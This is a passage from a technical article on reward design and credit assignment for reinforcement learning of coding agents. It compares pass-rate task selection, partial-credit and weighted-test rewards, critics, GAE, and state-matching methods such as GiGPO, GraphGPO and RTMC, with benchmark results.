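It takes less compute to avoid sampling tasks that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. The variance of a binary reward is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on the task. This peaks at p = 0.5, so tasks that the policy solves about half the time seem like the natural choice.

Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, tested that idea. One 9-billion-parameter model played two roles, planting bugs in real repositories and then repairing them, over three rounds of 12,000 tasks. The base agent solved 42.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers varied the reward rule for the bug-planting role and measured the repair agent's performance after the third round.

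| What earned a planted bug a high reward | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty: 1 − p | 47.4 |
| Closeness to p = 0.5, falling off in a straight line | 48.2 |
| Closeness to p = 0.5, falling off in a bell curve | 48.8 |
| Agreement with the update from trusted tasks | 50.4 |
| Agreement multiplied by the bell curve | 50.6 |

Rewarding difficulty did worst because it favours nearly impossible tasks, where every attempt in a group fails. Aiming for p = 0.5 helped, but the researchers found that it often picked bugs in obscure library internals, which the agent sometimes fixed by luck without learning anything it could reuse.

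Their own rule rewards tasks that would push the model in a useful direction. The trainer estimates the policy gradient on 100 trusted held-out tasks, using eight attempts at each, and computes a separate gradient from the attempts at each candidate task. The candidate's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. This rule picked more common mistakes, such as off-by-one loop bounds and arguments in the wrong order. Adding a preference for p = 0.5 changed the score by one task in 500, presumably because tasks whose attempts all get the same score already produce little or no gradient.

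The comparison took about 1.3 of the 15 hours in each round. It depends on having trusted tasks that resemble the target. Using 20 trusted tasks instead of 100 lowered the score by 1.2 points, and computing the direction once without refreshing it lowered the score by 1.4. Neighbouring rows of the table differ by eight tasks or fewer, so the order of the middle rows could change in another run. The three-point gap between difficulty and agreement is more convincing.

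Any rule based on a task's pass rate, p, requires an estimate of p, which takes repeated attempts. If a task has a 5 percent pass rate, eight attempts will all fail about two thirds of the time, so a trainer can easily mistake the task for an impossible one.

Starting with easier tasks is a simpler approach. After the 156 empty steps, Verma advised starting with tasks the model already gets right occasionally and raising the difficulty as it improves. Wang and Ammanabrolu found some support for this on SWE-Gym, a collection of real repository tasks. They sorted the tasks from one project by the size of their test suites and trained Qwen3-8B only on the easy ones. The score on medium tasks rose from 2.8 to 7.6 percent, as much as it did with training on medium tasks, and the score on hard tasks rose by 3.6 points, though the test set was very small. A curriculum also needs constant adjustment,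 because every attempt soon passes the easy tasks.

### Larger groups and longer attempts

Doubling the number of attempts per task makes it less likely that they all get the same score, but it doesn't raise the share of attempts that succeed. At a 5 percent pass rate, 1,600 attempts contain about 80 successes however the trainer groups them. Dividing them into 200 groups of eight gives about 67 groups with both successes and failures, while 100 groups of 16 gives about 56. Larger groups give a better estimate of the baseline, which makes the RLOO update less noisy without changing its average per attempt. With a fixed number of attempts, larger groups also mean fewer different tasks in each update.

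Raising p itself helps more, and sometimes the obstacle is just a limit the trainer set. Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, cut every answer off at 256 tokens, so every attempt failed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent of answers hit the limit, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

Wang and Ammanabrolu saw a similar effect with repository tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with different limits on the number of tool calls.

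| Tool calls allowed (token limit) | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (3,000) | 3 | 3 |
| 25 (4,000) | 4 | 18 |
| 40 (6,000) | 4 | 22 |

With a limit of ten calls, training achieved nothing. An agent that runs out of calls while still looking for the right file fails every time, whatever it did before that. The researchers raised the token limit along with the number of calls, so we can't tell from the table which change mattered. Even the largest token limit is far below the average of 47,000 tokens per attempt that Cui and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model wrote. Longer attempts also take more compute, and each one spreads its single score over more turns.

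### Partial credit

A reward with more than two values can distinguish between failed attempts. Partial credit does this by rewarding the share of tests passed, which is already available from the test results.

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared the two rewards by training on 90 SWE-Gym tasks and evaluating on 25. Training used groups of four and 15 passes through the data. They also tried replacing the project's own tests with suites written by two language models, CodeRM-8B and GPT-4.1.

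| Reward during training | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.0 |
| Binary, project's tests | 4.2 |
| Share of project's tests passed | 22.0 |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2 |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3 |

Partial credit raised the reported score fivefold, where the binary reward had not helped, but the score may measure tests passed rather than bugs fixed. Wang and Ammanabrolu state in their set-up that on SWE-Gym they report the share of the test suite that passes, but they label these results as success rates. With 25 tasks, the percentage solved in a single evaluation would be a multiple of four, and 4.2, 7.2, 9.3 and 22 are not. Unless they are averages over repeated evaluations, they are probably pass shares. In that case the partial-credit reward trained the policy on almost exactly the quantity in the table, while the binary reward trained it on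 something stricter, and the table does not show how many bugs either policy fully fixed.

When the score is the share of tests passed, a base model that changes nothing should score far above 4 percent, because pass-to-pass tests succeed on an untouched repository. The measure must leave those tests out or give zero to most unfinished attempts.

If the figures do count solved tasks, the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10 for one task in 25 against six in 25, and about 0.19 for one against five.

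The arithmetic still predicts that the binary reward would fail. At a true pass rate of 4 percent, all four attempts get the same score in at least 85 percent of groups. That leaves at most about 14 of the 90 tasks giving any signal in each pass through the data, or at most about 200 groups in the whole run. A binary reward can work when the policy already solves a fair share of its training tasks. Together AI's 32-billion-parameter model, which did learn from one, started at 23 percent on SWE-bench Verified and used groups of eight. At that pass rate and group size, the formula gives a share of same-score groups as low as 12 percent.

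### How partial credit can mislead

Counting tests is a problem because most of them check things the agent has not touched. According to Cui and colleagues, pass-to-pass tests usually outnumber fail-to-pass tests by one or even two orders of magnitude.

A task near the SWE-bench median has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, an empty patch scores 98 percent (51 of 52), while a patch that fixes the bug but breaks two other functions scores 96 percent (50 of 52). GRPO magnifies this difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny when the scores are so close. If seven attempts submit an empty patch and the eighth submits the flawed fix, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages the only attempt that fixed the bug.

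Trainers can guard against this by scoring the two kinds of test separately, as Mehta and colleagues did. Xiao and colleagues add three parts: 0.5 for passing everything, up to 0.3 for the share of fail-to-pass tests repaired and up to 0.2 for the share of pass-to-pass tests preserved. Before normalisation, an empty patch scores 0.2 and the flawed fix about 0.49. They normalise each part separately across the group before adding, so the flawed fix in the example would gain 2.65 for the repair and lose 2.65 for the damage, leaving it level with the empty patches. When they replaced this method with ordinary GRPO, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4 to 48.6 percent.

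Separating the two kinds of test does not help if the target tests differ in difficulty. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied programming puzzles with many tests each. It counted a test as easy if over 80 percent of the programs Qwen3-8B wrote before any training passed it. In 53 percent of the puzzles, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy. A program can beat the group average by passing a few more of these easy tests, and progress on the decisive tests hardly changes the score.

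Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight. Let ρⱼ be the share of the group's programs that pass test j. The weight is

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ)

The numerator shrinks as a test gets easier, with α set to 2. N(ρⱼ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred easy tests together have the influence of one. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. A program's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. For example, a puzzle might have 100 easy tests, which 95 percent of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20 percent pass.

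| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty alone | 13.50 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Only the last row ranks B higher. Making the hard tests worth more is not enough, because there are so many easy ones.

VeRPO applies this reward to each program the model submits and adds a separate advantage for the final binary outcome, so that solving the whole puzzle still matters. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 puzzles with ten attempts at each and up to four submissions per attempt. Under the binary reward, 60 to 70 percent of groups were uniform, while VeRPO kept that share below 25 percent for most of training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first sample.

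| Benchmark | Binary | Share of tests | Share of tests + binary | VeRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Plus | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 60.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.3 | 45.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Codeforces | 31.6 | 29.4 | 35.8 | 40.4 |

Rewarding the unweighted share of tests passed produced fewer groups in which every attempt got the same reward than the binary reward did, but it led to lower benchmark scores on three of the five benchmarks. Adding the binary outcome to that share beat the binary reward alone on all five and achieved about half of VeRPO's gain on most of them. Reweighting the tests accounted for the rest of the gain, mainly on the hardest problems, and took a tenth of a second per training iteration. A run with Qwen3-4B scored 3.5 points higher on average than the binary reward.

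These programs are self-contained, and Wang and colleagues distinguish their setting from repository work. Every submission is a complete solution run against every test, so the agent never has to find the right file or plan a long search. In the repository example, the weights would at least favor the fix. With seven empty patches and one fix that breaks two functions, the formula gives the fix about 0.91 and each empty patch about 0.18. But Wang and colleagues did not train a repository agent with it, and many repository tasks have few tests to reweight. The DeepChem task has one fail-to-pass test and no others, so partial credit there is the same as a binary reward.

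Failed attempts with the same score can still be ranked using the records of what the agent did. Wu and colleagues had the policy compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task and judge which had made more progress, for instance by searching the right part of the repository. The policy saw the developers' patch when comparing attempts, but not while working on the task. Its preferences became a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, too little for a failure to outrank a pass. After 270 training steps, Qwen3-14B reached 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified with these adjustments and 31.0 percent without them. After 400 steps, the figures were 34.7 and 32.1 percent. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9 percent, so the gain came from the ranking. Qwen3-32B improved by only 1.1 points, from 34.4 to 35.5 percent, which is within the range of the standard deviation between evaluation runs (0.8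 to 1.7 points).

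## Dividing one final score among dozens of turns

When a group contains both passes and failures, GRPO and RLOO can compare them, but only as whole attempts, so every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage. *Credit assignment* means finding out which actions caused the result.

In an invented example, a scheduling library skips the last day of every month and also gets February wrong in leap years. Fixing both problems takes two changes to one file, `calendar.py`, and the policy succeeds half the time. A trainer samples two attempts, and only attempt A passes, so GRPO and RLOO both give +1 to every turn of attempt A and −1 to every turn of attempt B. The last column shows how much each step changed the chance of success, information a real trainer doesn't have.

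| Attempt | What the agent did | Advantage it received | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | Runs the user's script and reproduces the bug | +1 | +0.05 |
| A | Reads six files of unrelated email code | +1 | −0.05 |
| A | Opens `calendar.py` | +1 | +0.15 |
| A | Makes an edit that stops the library from loading | +1 | −0.20 |
| A | Reads the error and undoes the edit | +1 | +0.20 |
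| A | Corrects the last day of the month | +1 | +0.10 |
| A | Adds the leap-year rule | +1 | +0.20 |
| A | Submits | +1 | +0.05 |
| B (fails) | Reproduces the bug | −1 | +0.05 |
| B | Opens `calendar.py` straight away | −1 | +0.15 |
| B | Corrects the last day of the month | −1 | +0.10 |
| B | Submits without the leap-year rule | −1 | −0.80 |

The update makes the email detour and the broken edit more likely, and it penalizes B's three good steps as strongly as its one bad one. Both attempts correct the last day of the month, but that edit gets +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the two effects roughly cancel. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing et al., 2026) describes the same two errors in general terms: redundant actions are rewarded when an attempt succeeds, and useful actions are penalized when it fails. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment,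 cites one set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt on SWE-bench. In an attempt that long, a single wrong call on turn 3 can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct turns after it.

These errors shrink as the trainer collects more attempts. Other attempts that read the email code will fail, and others that go straight to `calendar.py` will pass, so on average each action gets about the credit it deserves. The shared score is a noisy signal, and how noisy depends on the number of turns.

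### How much of the score belongs to one turn

In the last column, A's changes add up to +0.5 and B's to −0.5. Each total is the attempt's reward minus the 50 percent chance it started with. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, prove that this holds for any attempt with a terminal reward. Let Mₜ be the probability that the attempt will pass, given everything that happened before turn t. At the first turn, this is the policy's pass rate on the task, p. After the last turn, it is the reward itself, 1 or 0. If Dₜ = Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ is the change during turn t, then

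R − p = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T

The policy gradient multiplies this sum by ∇ log π for each turn. Bai and colleagues show that, on average, only the turn's own change contributes. The earlier changes contribute zero on average because they were fixed before the model wrote turn t, and the average of ∇ log π is zero. The later changes also contribute zero on average because Mₜ averages over everything that could follow, so each later change has an average of zero whatever happened before it. In any one attempt, however, the sum that multiplies turn t's ∇ log π still includes the other T − 1 changes.

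A simple model shows how large that part is. Suppose the T changes are independent and all have the same variance, σ². The variance of the reward is then Tσ², and the turn receiving credit accounts for

σ² / (Tσ²) = 1/T

One training run by Cui and colleagues averaged 47 turns per episode. If turns contribute equally and independently to the variance of the final score, each accounts for about 2 percent of it, and the other 98 percent is noise for judging that turn. If the policy passes half the time, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the change due to a single turn has one of 0.5/√47, or about 0.07. The trainer has to detect an effect of about 7 percentage points in a score that always lands 50 points above or below its average.

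Averaging over n attempts divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. Reducing the noise to the size of a typical turn's effect would take 46 attempts, and reducing it to half that size would take about 184. Groups of eight or 16 are far too small for this. Training can still work because attempts at different tasks update the same parameters. For example, opening the file named in an error message is a similar decision in thousands of attempts, and Together AI's run had about 100,000 in total.

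Equal variance across turns is unrealistic, because a few turns usually decide the result. If five of the 47 turns accounted equally for all the variance, each would explain 20 percent of it, and the reward would be only noise for the other 42. So 1/T understates the share explained by each decisive turn and overstates it for the rest.

Turns also depend on one another. Opening `calendar.py` is worth 15 points only because this policy can often write the fix once it has the file. For a weaker policy that never writes the fix, the same sensible search doesn't change the result, so it earns no credit. The model still captures the main tendency, that the final score of a longer attempt carries less information about each turn. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, found the same pattern.

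### Using a critic to isolate each turn

The group mean that GRPO and RLOO subtract is an estimate of p, the chance of success before the first turn. It removes the difference between easy and hard tasks, but none of the noise from other turns. Subtracting the chance of success just before turn t does more:

R − Mₜ = Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁ + … + D_T

Subtracting Mₜ cancels the changes from all earlier turns, which removes none of the noise for the first turn, all of it for the last, and about half on average. A critic's prediction V(t) estimates Mₜ, so replacing Mₜ with V(t) turns the left side into the simple PPO advantage, R − V(t).

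To remove the later changes as well, the trainer can replace the final result with the critic's next prediction, which is called *bootstrapping*. For a turn with no reward of its own, the credit is

δₜ = V(t+1) − V(t)

and for the last turn it is R − V(t). With a perfect critic, δₜ equals Dₜ, the last column of the table. Attempt B then gets +0.15 for opening the right file, and almost all the blame falls on the early submission.

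Generalized advantage estimation blends the two versions:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 the trainer uses only the critic's next prediction, and at λ = 1 the sum becomes R − V(t) again. (The formula also usually includes a discount factor, which is 1 here.)

The cost of a small λ is *bias*, an error that stays the same however many attempts the trainer collects. Suppose the critic rates every state that follows a test run 20 points too high. At λ = 0, running the tests gets an extra +0.2 every time, whether or not it helped, and the policy learns to run them more often. Bai and colleagues work out the size of this error. If e_k is the critic's error at turn k, the gradient is off by

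(1 − λ) · Σ λ^(k−t−1) · E[ ∇ log π(turn t) · e_k ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of turns with k later than t. At λ = 1 the whole expression is zero, because a wrong critic is then only a poor baseline.

In their mathematics experiments, Bai and colleagues move λ closer to 1 as attempts get longer. Under their formula, the final result still reaches the first token at about half strength, so the critic removes only some of the noise but also adds less bias.

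*VinePPO*, a study of credit assignment in language models, found that PPO's critic often fails to identify which reasoning steps contribute to success.

### Critics in text games

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared PPO, RLOO and GRPO on TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. The agent types commands to move between rooms and handle objects until it completes a quest. The easier games have two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, and the harder ones have four rooms, six objects and an eight-step quest. The table shows the percentage of games won by two sizes of Qwen2.5.

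| Game and model | Before training | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 1.5 billion parameters | 15 | 88 | 51 | 18 |
| Harder, 1.5 billion | 1 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| Easier, 7 billion | 65 | 98 | 97 | 79 |
| Harder, 7 billion | 28 | 72 | 47 | 36 |

PPO was best in every row, and on the harder games it was the only method that taught the small model anything.

The critic may not explain all of PPO's lead. GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in dividing by the standard deviation, yet the small model won 51 percent of the easier games with RLOO and 18 percent with GRPO. Such a large gap between similar methods suggests that settings such as the learning rate may have affected the results, including PPO's.

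Wang and Ammanabrolu also varied how often the game gave a reward, using the 7-billion-parameter model on another set of TextWorld games. The model won 29 percent of these games before training.

| Average steps per reward | PPO (%) | RLOO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (reward for finishing only) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

With a reward about every three steps, PPO finished with the same score it started with, while RLOO gained 26 points. The rewards must have carried useful information, since RLOO learned from them. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that the best frequency of rewards depends on the algorithm. They did not test why PPO failed, and a single unlucky run could produce the same result.

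These are text games, and the harder ones in the first comparison allow at most 24 moves. A critic has far less to learn about a few rooms and objects than about a codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines. Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO for their own repository tasks because it took less computation there.

### Training a critic on repair tasks

Bai and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com trained a critic for coding agents while trying to reproduce an earlier method that samples only one attempt per task. In that method, each attempt can enter training as soon as it finishes, while GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in the group. But a single attempt has no others to compare with, so the method depends on its critic, and its developers had not released the pretrained critic they used.

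The team first built a critic by copying the policy, giving the copy a new output that predicts a single number, and training it alongside the policy. They measured the critic's quality by *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. In experiments where Qwen3-4B solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, explained variance was about −5 when the policy updates began, passed zero around step 36, and reached about 0.4 at step 200. The critic's errors therefore mostly determined the early updates. The model trailed GRPO by 6.0 points on competition problems at step 100 but led by 1.4 by step 500.

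When the model solved the same kind of problems without the interpreter, writing one long answer, the critic version was still 1.7 points behind GRPO at step 500. This fits the idea that a critic helps most when there are separate turns to tell apart, though both gaps are small.

Li²SAO, the team's own method, starts with groups of attempts because the critic is unreliable at first. It initially samples eight attempts per task and trains the policy with ordinary GRPO advantages, while training the critic to predict each attempt's reward minus the group mean. Subtracting the mean prevents the critic from doing fairly well just by learning which tasks are easy. An additional loss pushes the critic's final prediction for a passing attempt above its prediction for a failing one. Once the critic ranks and predicts outcomes well enough, training switches permanently to one attempt per task.

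Bai and colleagues tested this on repository repair with two 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns and received a binary reward. Each run had 200 training steps of 256 attempts, or about 51,000 attempts in total. The table gives the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Qwen3-30B (%) | Qwen3-Coder-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.6 | 49.2 |
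| GRPO | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| DAPO | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| GSPO | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| One attempt per task, critic from the start | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li²SAO | 27.2 | 54.2 |

Li²SAO came first on both models, but its lead over GSPO, the best method without a critic, was seven tasks out of 500 on one and three on the other. Repeated runs of the same agent commonly differ by that much. The gain may also come from something other than better credit for each turn. After the switch, each update covers 256 different tasks instead of 32, and the attempts are fresher because none of them has to wait for a group. Both changes could help even if the critic distinguished between turns no better than GRPO does.

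Li²SAO's time savings are easier to measure. On the mathematics problems with the interpreter, 500 steps took 33.1 hours with Li²SAO and 48.7 with GRPO, with the processors split the same way between training and sampling. With more processors assigned to sampling, GRPO still took 39.6 hours.

### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

A trainer can also estimate the chance of success at a given point without a critic, by looking at how other attempts fared from the same point. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced this idea as GiGPO. After sampling a group, the trainer searches the attempts for states that occur more than once and collects all the actions that the agent took from each one. It needs no extra attempts. The advantage of a turn that starts in state s is

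Aₜ = A_attempt + ω · (Rₜ − μₛ) / σₛ

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage. Rₜ is the final reward discounted for the turns that remain, γ^(T−t) · R, with γ slightly below 1. μₛ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of Rₜ over all turns that start in s, and ω sets the weight of the comparison. The discount favours quick successes, so GiGPO can distinguish a direct route from a detour even when every attempt passes. When every attempt fails, all the returns are zero and the comparison can't distinguish better turns from worse ones.

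Comparing attempts from the same state removes the noise from earlier turns, as a critic's baseline does, but leaves the noise from later ones. In the calendar example, both attempts reach a state where they have reproduced the bug but opened no files. A then opens the email code, and B opens `calendar.py`. Because A eventually passes, GiGPO's second term rewards opening the email code and penalises opening the right file. This error averages out only if enough attempts pass through that state and take each route.

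GraphGPO uses more of the information in the group. It merges all the attempts into one graph, with states as points and actions as links between them. It then credits each action by how much it shortens the path to a successful state:

credit = d(state before) − d(state after)

where d is the number of links on the shortest known path to success. Suppose two states in the calendar example count as the same when the repository's contents and the open file are the same. A's route shows that success is three steps from an open `calendar.py`: two edits and a submission. B's route shows that the agent can open that file directly, so the starting point is four steps away. Opening the file therefore earns +1 in both attempts, even though B failed. The first email file takes A from four steps away to nine and costs it 5 points, and the broken edit costs 1. If no attempt in the group succeeds, the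 graph has no successful state, so there is no distance to measure.

Huo and colleagues list the GraphGPO paper's results for both methods on two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text version of household chores with up to 50 steps, and WebShop is an imitation shopping site with up to 30. The models are the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B (%) | ALFWorld, 7B (%) | WebShop, 1.5B (%) | WebShop, 7B (%) |
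|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 11 to 13 points on ALFWorld and by 2 to 3 on WebShop. GraphGPO added another 1 to 5 points. The standard deviations across three random seeds were mostly 1 to 4 points, so the gains over GRPO are solid on ALFWorld but less certain on WebShop. PPO came last in every column, the opposite of its TextWorld result, so it's unclear from these games whether a critic is better than a group comparison.

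### Rollout trees for repositories

Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *RTMC*, adapted the idea to software repair. Their method arranges a group's attempts into a tree that starts at the issue text and branches wherever two attempts act differently. For each state s and action a, it computes

- Q(s, a), the average return of the attempts that took a in s
- V(s), the average return of all the attempts that reached s
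- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of every token in that action

The paper works through a tree of four attempts. The first takes one action and fails. The other three share a different first action. One of them then branches off and passes, while the other two share a second action before one passes and the other fails. Without a discount, V at the root is 2/4. The first action shared by three attempts has Q = 2/3, so its advantage is +1/6, while the first attempt's only action gets −1/2. The attempt that failed after a good start gets +1/6 for its first action, −1/6 for its second and −1/2 for its last. GRPO would have given all three of those actions the same negative advantage.

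When several attempts took the same action, averaging over all of them also reduces the noise from later turns. *Back to the Definition* (2026), which proposes its own graph-based method, argues that this averaging makes no essential difference and that RTMC's estimate is equivalent to GiGPO's.

Many states have only one visitor. Q and V are then the same number and the advantage is zero. RTMC therefore mixes V with the group's overall success rate P, giving P the weight of two extra visits:

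V′(s) = ( n·V(s) + 2P ) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of attempts that reached s. For a state with one visitor, this makes the advantage Rₜ − (Rₜ + 2P)/3, or two thirds of Rₜ − P. Apart from the discount, that is the same for every such turn in the attempt. Wherever an attempt is alone in the tree, RTMC has gone back to spreading one score over all the turns.

The discount also penalizes testing. An agent that submits immediately has a return of 1.0 and one that runs the tests first has about 0.98, so running the tests would get a negative advantage. To correct this, Wang, Zheng and Xu add a bonus of 0.05 for running code or tests after an edit. They describe it as reward shaping that cannot change which policy is best. However, that guarantee applies to bonuses that depend on the difference between two states, while an agent can collect this one again each time it reruns the tests.

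On SWE-bench Verified, RTMC solved 52.2 percent of tasks, 3.2 points (16 tasks) more than GRPO. In the ablation, the score rose from GRPO to step rewards and again from step rewards to the tree, so the tree accounts for only part of that gain.

### Why two repair attempts rarely reach the same state

In a household game, dozens of attempts may reach the same kitchen with the same objects, while the state of a code repair attempt includes the files the agent has changed, the scripts it has written and everything it has read. Two agents might make the same progress with different commands, such as `cat` and a file viewer that shows the same text, so raw histories almost never match.

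RTMC gets around this by replacing each action with a short signature. It sorts commands into ten categories, such as search, view, modify and test, and records the main file and sometimes the result. Viewing line 120 of a file and viewing line 180 count as the same action because both lines fall in the same block of 100. An edit's signature also includes a four-character code computed from the changed text, so different edits to the same file are kept separate. If the signatures are too coarse, the trainer averages the results of attempts that were in different situations, and if they are too fine, it has no matching attempts to average.

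Even with good signatures, attempts soon stop matching. Suppose two attempts choose matching actions half the time at each turn. The probability that their histories are still the same is about 3 percent after five turns and about 0.1 percent after ten. A group of 16 attempts contains 120 pairs, so about four pairs would still match after five turns and probably none after ten. Edits tend to come later than that, once the agent has searched and read, so the method can compare the first few searches but not the edits that decide the result. This may be why GiGPO and GraphGPO scored 58.4 and 59.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified in tests by Cui and colleagues, little better than the 58.2 percent they got with GRPO.

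Comparing attempts with matching histories can also mislead because, as Zhang points out, two attempts with identical text may be in different situations. For example, a background process may still be running in one of them. Zhang proves that a trainer with only the text, action and outcome sometimes cannot tell whether an action helped or hurt. A reliable comparison restores the same environment, tries both actions and lets the same policy continue from each.

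Some methods create such branches on purpose. *RTPO* (2026) starts several sibling attempts from one state and uses their results as the baseline for that turn, though its published comparison covers mathematics problems, where the trainer has no repository to restore. VinePPO also estimates the value of intermediate states by sampling new continuations from them. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that a branch from a random point takes about half as much compute as a full attempt. Four full attempts with two branches each would therefore take about as much compute as eight full attempts and produce 12 final results. For a coding agent, each branch would also need a copy of the sandbox as it stood at the turn where the branch starts, including installed packages and running processes.

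*DeRL-SWE* avoids the matching problem by replacing the long attempt with two stages, finding the place to change and then writing the change. The trainer samples several repairs for each proposed location and rewards the location according to how often they succeed. Every comparison starts from the same location by design, and the gradient estimate is unbiased. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 47.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. The method depends on a fixed two-stage sequence, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that searches, edits, runs tests and then searches again.

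## Why file edits are hard to credit

An agent spends most of an attempt reading and searching, but only the turns that change files can change the test results. In the training run by Cui and colleagues that averaged 47 turns per attempt, the software replayed every change to the repository in a second sandbox and ran the tests there, 38,330 times in 9,600 attempts. About four turns per attempt, or one in twelve, therefore changed the code.

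Edits are this rare only in bug repair. When the same team trained a model to write whole repositories from a specification, at least 27 of about 112 turns per attempt changed files. By contrast, *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.9 edits per task for an agent running GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model made no edits in 27.8 percent of its SWE-bench runs, which guaranteed those runs a score of zero.

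In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an agent's result depends on its first fix. They ran a 72-billion-parameter agent three times on SWE-bench Verified. Another model marked the point in each attempt where the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet rerun any tests. At that point the code already solved the task in 605 of the 1,500 attempts, about 84 percent of the final total of 718.

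In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) replayed frontier models' successful attempts and ran the tests after every code change. They labeled the first change that passed the tests as the *decisive step*. They then measured the probability that each of ten base models (models before any fine-tuning) assigned to the recorded actions. The probabilities at the decisive step predicted the models' later ranking on SWE-bench Verified better than the average over all steps did, with a rank correlation of 0.964 compared with 0.915. But the decisive step may not deserve all the credit, because it may only complete a fix that earlier edits began.

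### How one edit can flip the score

A single edit can change several places at once. Suppose a fix has three parts and the policy gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently. It gets all three right in 51 percent of attempts. Even when the first part is right, the attempt fails 36 percent of the time because of the other two, and GRPO then penalizes the correct part along with the rest. These figures are calculated from a simple model, not measured, but a binary reward can hide a correct change this way whenever a fix has more than one part.

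A passing patch can contain changes it didn't need, and a reward that comes only at the end reinforces them along with the necessary ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes splitting agents' patches into blocks of adjacent lines and testing which blocks each patch needs in order to pass. In a pilot, most of the extra edits were changes to test files, which the benchmark's own tests can't grade.

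A syntax error can do more damage than a logic error. If an edit leaves out a bracket, Python can't load the file, and every test that imports it fails, including tests of features unrelated to the bug. This follows from how Python works, and the studies here don't measure how often it determines the outcome of an attempt. Zhang and colleagues measured a milder failure, in which the editing tool rejects a badly formatted edit. Most tools require the model to quote the old text exactly, so a single wrong space can get an edit rejected. GPT-5 had 6.6 percent of its edits rejected, and three other models had between 18 and 24 percent. A rejected edit leaves the file unchanged and returns an error, so the agent can try again.

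Similar edits can also get opposite scores. Yu and colleagues had strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8, propose edits at the decisive step of a recorded attempt, and kept the ones that failed the tests. They then asked three base models to pick the recorded edit, which had passed, from four options where the other three were failed edits. The base models chose correctly 33 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so a model can find it hard to tell passing and failing edits apart even when they follow exactly the same history. Yu and colleagues also note that a single character can make the difference, but they don't report how often it does.

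### Replaying an attempt with a different edit

A researcher could directly measure how much edits vary by restoring the repository to its state before an edit, sampling many alternative edits, and comparing the spread of results with the spread after different searches. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close by turning a small version of this experiment into a training method.

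Their trainer picks up to four turns in each attempt, favouring those where the policy was uncertain and those that changed something. File edits get the highest weight (1.0), then shell commands (0.75), focused tests (0.25) and plain reading (0). At each chosen turn, the trainer restores the sandbox, samples a different action, and lets the policy continue to the end. The advantage for the original action is

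A = R(actual attempt) − R(alternative attempt)

All other turns keep the ordinary group comparison.

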